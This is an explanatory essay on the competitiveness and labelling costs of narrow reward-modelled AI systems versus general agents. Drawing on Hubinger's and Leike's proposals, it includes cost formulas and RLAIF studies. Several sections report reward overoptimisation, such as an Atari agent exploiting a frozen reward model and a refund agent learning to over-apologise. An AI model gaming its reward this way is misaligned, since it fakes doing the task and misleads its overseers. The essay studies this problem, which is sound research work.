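# Can many narrow AI systems trained on learned rewards compete with general autonomous agents?

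## The proposal and the two tests of competitiveness

Narrow reward modelling is a proposed method for building advanced AI systems. A developer chooses one task, collects people's judgements of how well a system performs it, and trains a second model to predict those judgements. The system then learns to raise the score that the second model predicts. The developer builds a separate system for each task, which produces a collection of specialists instead of one general agent that takes on almost any job. The main argument for specialists is safety, because a system confined to situations covered in its training has less room to behave in ways that nobody has checked. But a safer method changes little if developers cannot afford it, or if the people who pay for AI want something it cannot produce.

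*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the method "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools" and judges it, like the ten other proposals, on both safety and competitiveness. Evan Hubinger wrote the overview while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He warned that he had picked a particular version of each proposal, which its proponents might not endorse. The core of the narrow reward modeling proposal comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind by Leike, Krueger and colleagues.

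### The training loop

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to give a refund and writes a reply. A human judge reviews records of what the agent saw and did, and might, for example, choose the better of two. These judgements train the reward model. The agent then practises on many more requests while the reward model scores its attempts. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the agent, making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge then reviews the agent's new behaviour, and the process repeats.

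Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. Because the judge supplies only the goal, nobody has to score every attempt, which would be infeasible with learning algorithms that could take weeks of real time to master a single Atari game. The judge also does not need to be able to do the task, as long as evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks but not all. For example, a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to find, unless it comes with an explanation.

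The human feedback has to continue while the agent trains. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score kept rising while the actual game score plummeted, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated and there were no new judgements to correct the error. This problem, called reward overoptimisation, affects the cost of training. One batch of labels bought at the start may not be enough, because the judges need to see what the current agent does (researchers call such feedback on-policy data). A developer training many narrow systems needs a supply of these judgements for each one.

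Hubinger adds a rule to this loop that the agent should halt when an input is too unlike its training inputs. If the refund agent receives a letter from a lawyer, for example, it stops and leaves the case to a person. Each halt reduces the value of automation, and the loss compounds over long jobs. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of halting at each step, it will finish a 20-step job without halting only about 36% of the time.

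He also has humans inspect the reward model and the agent with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network computes internally. The inspectors feed their findings back into training, and if a model looks dangerous, the developer can discard it and start again. They work without help from the model, and fifty narrow systems would give them a hundred models to examine. They might look for myopia, which means that the agent considers only the current step or episode of work and does not act for gains beyond it. Hubinger notes that this check might work only where the reward itself is myopic, which could fairly seriously limit where the method can be used. Checking for myopia over whole episodes instead of single steps would loosen the limit, but he expects it to be harder.

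The 2018 agenda also includes a recursive extension, in which agents trained on simpler, narrower tasks help the human judge a more capable agent. For example, a person judging a machine-written novel could rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Hubinger counts the extension as a separate proposal because the recursion leads towards a general system.

### How comparisons become a score

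Judges mostly give comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for output A, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one refund reply a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first reply about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

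Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks the first reply and 1.31 if the judge picks the second. In the second case, training lowers the first reply's score and raises the second's by an amount proportional to 0.73, the probability the model gave to the reply the judge rejected. Over many pairs, the scores settle where the predictions best fit the judges' choices.

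The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. A score of 2 from the refund reward model therefore does not mean the same quality as a 2 from a reward model for drafting contracts, and comparing the two does not help a manager divide effort between the jobs. The formula also assumes that all outputs lie on one scale. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time, no set of scores fits, because each of the three differences would have to be 1, but differences around a cycle must add up to 0.

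Real judges can produce such circles. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training models from human feedback lists them among the ways human preferences violate the theory behind a single score, along with preferences that drift during labelling and answers that depend on how the question is put. Lambert also objects that one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else. This last problem is probably milder for a narrow system, since refund replies differ from one another in fewer respects than a general assistant's replies to the whole range of requests. But narrowing the task does not make the judges' preferences more consistent.

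### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

Hubinger divided competitiveness into two tests. The first, training competitiveness, is whether a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. The second, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system would do the work people want from advanced AI. He included both because a proposal can be perfectly safe and still useless. Doing nothing, for example, causes no catastrophe directly, but it leaves the world as it would otherwise have been.

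Whether a method passes the training test depends on how far ahead the developer is. A method that adds six months may be acceptable to a developer two years ahead of its rivals but not to one a month ahead. Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 agenda, later distinguished three burdens of making a system safe in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: worse performance, development expense (researchers' time, computing power, pay for human feedback) and delay before release. Expense and delay together correspond roughly to Hubinger's training test. Leike's performance tax is narrower than Hubinger's performance test because it compares the system only with an unaligned version of itself. A refund agent could be as good as any other refund agent, and so carry no performance tax, but still fail Hubinger's test because the buyer wanted one system for the whole office.

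Hubinger left open whether the approach is competitive on training. He thought it depended on how efficiently reward modelling uses computing power and data on hard-to-specify tasks, compared with alternatives such as imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations. He saw a major advantage in reward modelling's need for only feedback, which can be easier to obtain and more reliable than demonstrations. But his assessment concerns teaching one system one task, so it doesn't address what a developer would pay to train hundreds of systems.

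He was more doubtful that narrow systems could compete on performance. He wrote that the method's performance is likely to depend heavily on whether truly general advanced AI is practically feasible and economically necessary. He referred readers to Eric Drexler, who argues that a growing collection of task-focused services could do what people expect of a general agent.

Narrow systems are uncompetitive only where generality is both available and worth paying for. If nobody can build general systems, narrow ones face no general competitor. If general systems are possible but few customers need their generality, specialists can still win on price or reliability. Companies now sell agents that handle many kinds of work, so the outcome now depends largely on the second condition, whether customers need generality. However, Hubinger wrote of "truly general" systems, and present products may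 fall short of that.

A proposal might pass the performance test by doing well in only a few valuable areas, depending on why people want the technology. Hubinger discusses a related proposal, "STEM AI", which would train a model purely on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He considers this restriction a serious drawback, but thinks that work such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

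A collection of narrow systems faces a trade-off between the two tests, because each added system widens the range of work the collection can do but also raises the training cost. Ten systems may be cheap to train but cover too little work, and a collection large enough to cover enough, perhaps ten thousand systems, may cost too much. The proposal is competitive only if a collection of some size passes both tests.

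### The general autonomous agent

The competitor in these comparisons is a general autonomous agent, a single system that takes on many kinds of task and carries out many steps without a human approving each one. Generality and autonomy are separate properties. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews general-purpose AI, defined as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. A chatbot that answers one question at a time fits that definition but has little autonomy. An Atari agent is autonomous but not general, since it makes thousands of moves without human approval and can only play its game.

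Anthropic's Claude Code is a current example of the combination. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model reads files, writes programs, runs them, looks at the errors and tries again. The user can let it proceed without confirming each command. It is used mainly for software, but the underlying model also drafts reports, analyses data and answers questions on most subjects.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which calls the training test "implementation competitiveness", discusses why general agents might do better than more restricted systems. Its most basic argument is that agents can make plans and strategies for reaching long-term goals. It adds that agents may be better at allocating their own time and attention. The paper compares agents with models that only predict text, so the argument applies only partly to narrow reward-modelled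 systems. A refund agent can also plan, but only within refunds. It cannot notice that one supplier causes most of the complaints and then renegotiate that supplier's contract, unless someone has built a second system for contracts and a way to pass the problem along.

### Three kinds of system that people call narrow

Whether narrow systems can compete with a general agent depends on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for systems with very different costs.

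A developer can train a model from scratch for one task, as in the early successes in Atari games and simulated motor control that Leike and colleagues cite. Such a model has no abilities outside its domain, so it is as reliably narrow as a model can be. It also begins with no knowledge of the world, which is a serious disadvantage for work that involves language and human intentions. In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues raise the possibility that agents which have learned broad real-world tasks may already have concepts close to what a judge wants to convey, which could make the goal much easier to teach. A developer who trained a hundred models from scratch for a hundred office tasks would have to teach each one to understand ordinary prose. Training from scratch is plausible mainly where a simulator can easily supply practice and the task needs little general knowledge.

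A developer can build many specialists from one base model, a large model trained on broad data, by fine-tuning a copy on the reward model for each task. The broad training happens only once. In January 2023 Hubinger and colleagues observed that developers spent the vast majority of computing power on this broad training, and guessed that fine-tuning mostly directs abilities the model already has. If they are right, each further specialist needs little beyond its feedback and a modest training run. This argument weakens as developers spend a larger share of computing power on training after the base model. A general agent can also start from the same base model, so to win, the specialist has to do its one task better, or more cheaply, than a copy trained on many tasks at once. Much of the base model's wider ability may survive fine-tuning, so the specialist's narrowness depends partly on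 the halting rule and on how the developer deploys it.

People also call a general model "narrow" when it has only been instructed to do one job, such as when a shop tells a commercial assistant to answer only refund requests. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing. But there is no reward model for refunds, so the assistant is not a narrow reward-modelled system in Hubinger's sense. Its developer may well have used reward modelling, but on judgements of every kind of request. A company that compares the instructed assistant with a general autonomous agent may therefore be comparing the same model under two sets of permissions, in which case a good result for the assistant counts in favour of general training.

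## What human feedback for one task costs

A developer who builds narrow systems with reward models has to pay for a separate set of human judgements for each task, which a business that only instructs a general assistant doesn't need. One judgement can cost less than a dollar, but a whole reward model costs far more, partly because consistent judgements take a lot of preparation and partly because the developer has to collect new ones as the agent changes.

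### The items on the bill

The developer first writes instructions for the annotators. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes these as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. For refunds, the developer would have to decide whether a polite refusal is better than a curt reply that grants the refund, and how to judge an agent that reached the right decision after opening the wrong order. Annotators then label a trial batch. The developer compares their choices with those of its own staff and rewrites the instructions that caused disagreements.

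*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the company Skywork AI that gives some idea of how much this preparation helps. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, the score rose to 71.4. When they also received notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, it rose to 72.1. The full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and running code, raised it to 74.2. The three sets initially differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is not. A developer who saves money on instructions and tools may pay for labels that barely improve the reward model.

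The whole bill for one task can be written as a formula:

C = S + k × (F + N × m × p / (1 − d))

S is the one-off cost of instructions and calibration, and k is the number of rounds of feedback. F is the fixed cost of a round, which covers computing power and the staff who manage the annotators, retrain the reward model and test the agent. N is the number of usable preference pairs the developer needs in each round, m is the number of people who judge each pair, and p is the price of one judgement. The formula divides by 1 − d, where d is the share of pairs the developer discards, because a developer who discards a fifth of the pairs has to order 125 to keep 100.

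Suppose the refund developer spends $20,000 on instructions and calibration. It wants 5,000 usable pairs in each of four rounds. It pays one person $1 to judge each pair and discards 20% of the pairs, so it orders 6,250 a round for $6,250. Fixed costs add $10,000 a round, which brings each round to $16,250 and the total to $85,000. Judgements account for $25,000 of the total, so halving the price per judgement would save about 15%.

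These figures are invented, and the most doubtful is the number of pairs.

### How many labels earlier projects needed

Most later work builds on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. On simulated robot tasks such as running, about 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the tasks' true reward. On Atari games, agents trained with about 5,500 comparisons matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and fell short on others. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

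Language tasks needed many more. In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Annotators spent thousands of hours on the labels. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by the people who posted, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed one ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

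OpenAI trained InstructGPT, released in 2022, to follow all kinds of instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Annotators preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. A year later, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for the chat version of Llama 2. In Meta's own human evaluation, that model performed about as well as the ChatGPT of the time.

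The number of labels rose from hundreds to more than a million as the job widened from one movement of a simulated robot to open conversation. The models also grew, and their developers wanted better results. Of these projects, the summarisation experiment is closest to a narrow reward-modelled system for office work, and it used three times as many labels as the 20,000 assumed for refunds. With 65,000 usable pairs, the bill for the refund task would rise from $85,000 to about $141,000. Because the fixed costs stay the same, the developer would get more than three times the labels for two-thirds more money.

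### What a label costs now

In a recent Skywork project, Liu and colleagues put the cost of an ordinary human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, with each taking between ten seconds and five minutes. They used fewer than 20 trained annotators. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, so labelling them all would have cost less than $350,000 even at the top price. The resulting reward models cover general conversation, coding, mathematics and safety, which is more than a narrow system would need.

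Several things kept the price down. Some authors labelled pairs without pay. The team prioritised pairs with a clear, uncontroversial answer and discarded those that annotators could not decide. AI models also checked many of the factual pairs in advance. A developer building a refund agent could not be so selective, because disputed cases are often where the agent most needs guidance.

The labelling was also slow. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort lasted about nine months. At that speed, the refund developer would need roughly two to three months to collect its 25,000 pairs, not counting retraining between rounds. A larger workforce would be faster but would need more calibration. The delay could matter more than the money to a developer with a lead of a few months over its rivals.

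Buying labels from an outside firm is faster but probably more expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract is about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. At Skywork's top price, that sum would buy more than 700,000 labels, so such a contract must cover either a very large dataset or much more expensive judgements. The first weeks are spent mostly on calibration, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The developer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline may not see that improvement by then and may have to keep collecting judgements on the outputs of a model it doesn't trust.

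Labelling firms also have a limited number of workers. Lambert reports that customers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead, and that vendors favour large budgets and well-known names. This puts a small company that wants one narrow system at a disadvantage. A developer that wants a hundred could combine the labelling work into one large contract and get better treatment, but each task would still need its own instructions and calibration.

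Developers can't use these prices to estimate what a doctor's or a lawyer's judgement costs. Liu and colleagues found pairs that were hard for anyone outside the field to judge, and used AI models with search tools for these to avoid paying experts. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites public estimates from 2023 of $1 to $50 an hour for annotation work of all kinds. Experienced lawyers, doctors and programmers can earn more than that in their usual jobs. If a lawyer charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to compare two drafts of a contract, one judgement costs $25, about 36 times Skywork's top price.

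Industry spending suggests that human work of this kind has become a major cost of training. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* adds up the estimated 2024 revenues of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the cost of computing power for the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

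The comparison probably overstates the ratio. The revenue figure covers all of the labelling companies' customers and every kind of data they sell, whereas the computing figure leaves out experiments, earlier research and data-centre construction. If experiments and abandoned runs used a little over twice as much computing power as the final runs, including them would make the two totals equal. However, the revenue figure leaves out annotators whom AI developers employ directly, which understates the ratio. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but they attribute this largely to Mercor's growth from a tiny base and don't expect it to continue.

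One of Zhu and Kang's case studies is SkyRL-SQL, a narrow system that turns questions into database queries. They report that it matches GPT-4o and o4-mini at this task. Training it took $360 of computing power and 600 annotated examples. Zhu and Kang assume that each example would cost $100 to produce, so the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. The $100 is a guess, and the examples were problems with checkable answers, not preference pairs. But even at $10 each, the data would cost about 17 times as much as the computing. When a narrow system starts from an existing base model, human work can account for almost all of the added cost.

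### Why one batch of labels is not enough

Most of the cost in the formula is proportional to k, the number of rounds. Reward overoptimisation is the main reason developers usually need more than one round.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each one, and used the large model to check whether the outputs had improved. The outputs got better at first and then worse, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

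For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score:

G(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how quickly real quality rises, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, with natural logarithms, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4, so the model is then no better than before training. A different method, in which the language model writes many answers and the reward model picks one, followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

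Some of the loss is noise, since picking the outputs with the highest scores also picks those the reward model happens to overrate. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to the trained model producing outputs unlike any the judges saw. Suppose the labelled refund replies with an apology were usually better than those without. The reward model learns to score apologies highly, and the agent learns to apologise in every sentence, which no annotator had marked down because no earlier agent had done it.

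Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over the same data did not change the true score, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. They also found that below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold comes from a broad mix of instructions, and the robot experiments of 2017 succeeded with fewer comparisons, so a narrow task might need fewer. Larger reward models were more robust for the same number of labels, so a developer can use more computing power in place of some human labeling.

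Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes them well, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

A developer can always stop at the peak, which costs nothing beyond the checks needed to find it. To go further, it needs another round of feedback. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If the developer covers the same total distance in k rounds instead of one, the final score rises by

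β × d × log k

With the numbers above and d at 7.4, one round gives a final score of zero, two rounds give about 2.6, four give 5.1 and eight give 7.7. Each doubling of the rounds adds about 2.6, so the second round adds as much as the third and fourth together. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expected the formula to fail if there were too many rounds or the rounds were too short. Their simulated judge also never made human mistakes such as misreading an instruction or preferring an answer that only looked right.

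In practice, too, feedback needs renewing. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 batches, using outputs from newer versions of the model, because its reward models lost accuracy on outputs unlike those they had learned from. Lambert also recommends on-policy data, meaning comparisons of outputs from the model being trained, though he adds that the need for it is poorly documented. If he is right, when a developer moves its specialists to a new base model, its old labels become less useful for every task at once. Labels also become outdated when the task changes, for example when the shop adopts a new returns policy.

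The developer of a general agent faces the same decay, so the need for fresh labels does not by itself count against narrow systems. But a collection of narrow systems has higher fixed costs. A hundred specialists with four rounds each require four hundred cycles of managing annotators, retraining and testing, while the developer of a general agent can cover many tasks in one cycle.

### How far more labels help

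A developer could also try to delay overoptimisation by buying a much larger first batch, but the returns diminish very quickly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the simulated set-up with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each dataset, they recorded the language model's best true score before overoptimisation set in. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest raises √(log M) by only 40%.

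The fit was close for reward models of three sizes, and the trend persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, but that curve also flattens. Aouad and colleagues derived a matching limit on how far training should move the system from its starting model. The permitted divergence should grow only with log M, and training past it on the same labels risks making the system worse.

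This moderately strengthens the case for a collection of narrow systems. A developer with 500,000 labels could use them all on one task or use 5,000 on each of a hundred tasks. Splitting them leaves √(log M) for each task at 81% of its single-task value. The fitted curves include a constant, so the real gains may differ by more than this, but splitting the labels a hundred ways reduces quality by much less than a factor of a hundred.

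A narrow task may also need fewer labels. In the theory behind the result, the limit on the gain depends on p multiplied by M, where p (unrelated to the price in the cost formula) is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It represents how well labels on one prompt carry over to others. Refund requests resemble one another far more than requests to a general assistant do. If that makes p ten times as large, a tenth of the labels would allow the same gain. Aouad and colleagues did not test this, because they deliberately used a diverse mix of prompts, including code and mathematics. They also used one fixed dataset, so their result does not show what fresh rounds of feedback would add. Since enlarging a fixed batch adds so little, a developer probably does better to keep each batch modest and spend the savings on another round.

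### Cheap tasks and expensive tasks

The price of a reward model depends heavily on whether annotators agree. Liu and colleagues had annotators relabel verified pairs without AI tools, and they matched the verified label on 81% of pairs with an objective answer and 76% of subjective ones. A developer can hire three annotators for each pair and take the majority view. If each is right 76% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time, for three times the price. But when annotators disagree because they want different things, as with the tone of a condolence letter, hiring more of them only measures the disagreement more precisely. The developer then has to choose whose preference counts and write that into the instructions.

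Human feedback costs more when outputs are long, even if the criteria are clear. A judge can compare two clips of a robot in seconds, but may need an hour to compare two twenty-page reports. Each comparison yields only one choice, and the choice between reports doesn't reveal which of their many differences decided it. Similarly, if a refund agent makes one bad decision in a 20-step case, a judge who compares whole cases may correctly mark it down without identifying the bad step. The developer can pay for judgements on separate steps, but then needs more of them.

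Using expert judges changes the cost more than any other factor. Suppose the refund developer also wants a system that reviews contracts. The developer keeps the same four rounds of 5,000 usable pairs, but now two lawyers judge each pair at $25 a judgement. Each round costs $322,500 and the total is $1.31 million, 95% of which goes to the lawyers. Halving the price of a judgement would save 48% of the total, compared with 15% for refunds. Cheap substitutes for human labels are therefore worth far more on expert tasks, where they are also harder to check.

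The developer could instead buy fewer expert labels. Buying 5,000 pairs in total rather than 20,000 cuts the lawyers' bill by three-quarters, while √(log M) falls by about 7%. The developer could also mix quick comparisons with slower, more reliable checks. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for a fixed budget. In one example, a content moderator can either glance at two AI risk assessments and pick the better one, or investigate the post and establish the truth at a higher price. They prove that some true answers are necessary, because estimates based only on comparisons can stay wrong however many comparisons the developer buys. Whether comparisons are worth adding depends on how much information they give for their price. The proof concerns estimating statistical quantities, not training reward models, but a developer working on contracts faces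 a similar choice between asking a lawyer which draft looks better and paying for a full review of one.

At these assumed prices, human feedback for a hundred tasks like refunds would cost $8.5 million, and for a hundred like contract review, $131 million. A large AI company could afford either. Covering most office work might take ten thousand systems. Feedback for those would cost $850 million if every task is as easy as refunds and $13.1 billion if every task needs lawyers. These totals exclude any labels the developer has to renew for a new base model.

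## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

Most of the estimated cost of human feedback for expert tasks is lawyers' pay for choosing between drafts. A language model can make the same kind of choice for a cent or two. If its choices are good enough, the cost of labels is no longer a serious obstacle to building many narrow systems. But model judges make systematic errors, and they are usually general models, so the developer of a specialised system ends up relying on the kind of system it is competing with.

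### How a model judge labels a pair

Suppose the refund developer wants a label for two replies to the same customer. It has the current agent answer the message twice, with enough randomness that the replies differ. It then gives a model judge the message, the shop's refund policy, both replies and an instruction to pick the reply that applies the policy correctly and explains the decision clearly. The judge outputs "1" or "2".

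The order of the replies can affect the judge's answer, so the developer asks again with the replies swapped. If the judge gives a reply a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 54% when it comes second, the average is 62%. The developer can train the reward model to predict that 62%, or record a win for that reply. The developer can also ask the judge many times in random order and take a majority vote. The rest of the training is the same as with human labels.

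### Constitutional AI and the first direct comparison

The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The researchers began with an assistant already trained on human feedback to be helpful. It answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. This new model wrote pairs of answers, and a model judge chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a single reward model on these 182,831 AI-labelled pairs together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

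Crowdworkers rated the finished assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. Part of the advantage probably came from a change of instructions. The earlier annotators had often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", whereas the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. Bai and colleagues could add the new preference to their principles, but the existing human labels still reflected the earlier one. A shop that changes its returns policy would benefit in the same way, because it could edit the judge's instructions and relabel its existing pairs of answers.

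Since the helpfulness labels still came from people, this experiment could not show whether AI feedback can replace human feedback altogether. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) made the first direct comparison. The researchers took existing preference pairs for three tasks and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a general model from Google. They used each reward model to train a model much smaller than PaLM 2 Large, and people compared the trained models' outputs.

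For summaries, evaluators preferred the system trained on AI labels to the untrained starting model 71% of the time, and the system trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when evaluators compared the two trained systems directly, they liked both equally. The system trained on AI labels was better at avoiding harmful answers. Evaluators rated 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for the system trained on human labels.

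The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's preferences between summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), yet it led to equally good summaries. A developer therefore can't judge a set of labels by the reward model's accuracy alone. Label quality still mattered. When Lee and colleagues compared two sets of AI labels that matched human choices 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, evaluators preferred the summaries from the system trained on the better-matching set 59% of the time. This was a single comparison between two systems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

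The 78% is about as high as the agreement between human annotators, which earlier researchers put at 73% to 77% for this dataset. But the 78% is somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the annotator was confident. They estimated that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

### What a fixed budget buys

Lee's team trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more AI labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at equal cost. It prices a human pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at $0.0102 for helpful conversation and $0.0194 for summarisation. At those prices, $400 buys 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic conversation pairs.

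A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic pairs, inventing a user's question or a Reddit-style post and then two responses to it. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the responses 32 times in random order, and its majority choice became the label. The researchers used either these pairs or human ones to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Another model judged each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts against reference answers. The win rate is the share of answers the judge preferred to the reference.

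Synthetic data produced high win rates on budgets of $200 to $400. Larger budgets mostly brought no further gains, and sometimes lowered win rates. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data limited performance, since every example came from the same small generator and judge.

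Models trained on human data improved more slowly but for longer. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, it didn't catch up at any budget tested. One model got worse at first. Its win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

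The summarisation result probably reflects the age of the human dataset more than any weakness in people's judgement. Its pairs date from 2020, and the new models first had to imitate the summaries in them, which were written by models of that time. The judge that labelled the synthetic summaries also had similar instructions to the judge that scored the final ones, including one to place less weight on polished prose. When Lee's team had people and a model label the same summaries, neither source did better.

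A model judge also scored the results, so it could have favoured models trained on another model judge's labels. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with the judge 78% and 66% of the time, but with each other only 60%. The judge was thus about as reliable as another human labeller, although 50 comparisons is a small sample. The researchers did not check the model that had labelled the training data.

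The human price is also an estimate, made by dividing the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid crowdworkers by the size of its dataset. Banerjee and colleagues found that their conclusions held at any price from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair, but Skywork AI's estimate for an ordinary pair was $0.10 to $0.70. At $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and human data would look competitive on helpfulness. A lower price would not make it competitive on summarisation, where 10,000 human pairs did worse than a few thousand synthetic ones.

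Synthetic labels could be cheaper as well. Judging accounted for about 99% of their cost, mostly because of the 32 votes. Extra votes help if a judge's mistakes are independent, but a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 randomly varied answers reduced agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Two votes, one in each order, might therefore work as well as 32 for about a sixteenth of the price.

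In the blog post *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) estimates that another method, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, costs $0.026 a pair. A little over half of that is for producing and judging the pairs, and the rest is for training. The estimate is rough, but it supports a price of a cent or two.

Paying human annotators does not guarantee better data. Banerjee and colleagues also tried preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on these made every model worse. Mixing human and synthetic pairs did not help either. When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, one model won 52% to 56% of its summarisation comparisons, compared with 59% using human data alone and 72% using synthetic data alone.

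These experiments used small models, and a stronger generator or judge might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve. They also used DPO, which trains no separate reward model, so they do not show how long a narrow system could train against a reward model built from cheap labels before overoptimisation set in. Lee's team did train reward models, but used much older general models and did not measure when overoptimisation began.

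### The cost of a collection with AI labels

At $0.0194 each, the 20,000 usable labels for the refund agent would cost about $390 instead of $25,000. The total would fall from $85,000 to just over $60,000, because the instructions, computing and staff would still cost the same. For contract review, the total would fall from $1.31 million to roughly the same $60,000. Long contracts cost more to process, but even if each label were twenty times as expensive, the labels would cost less than $8,000 in total.

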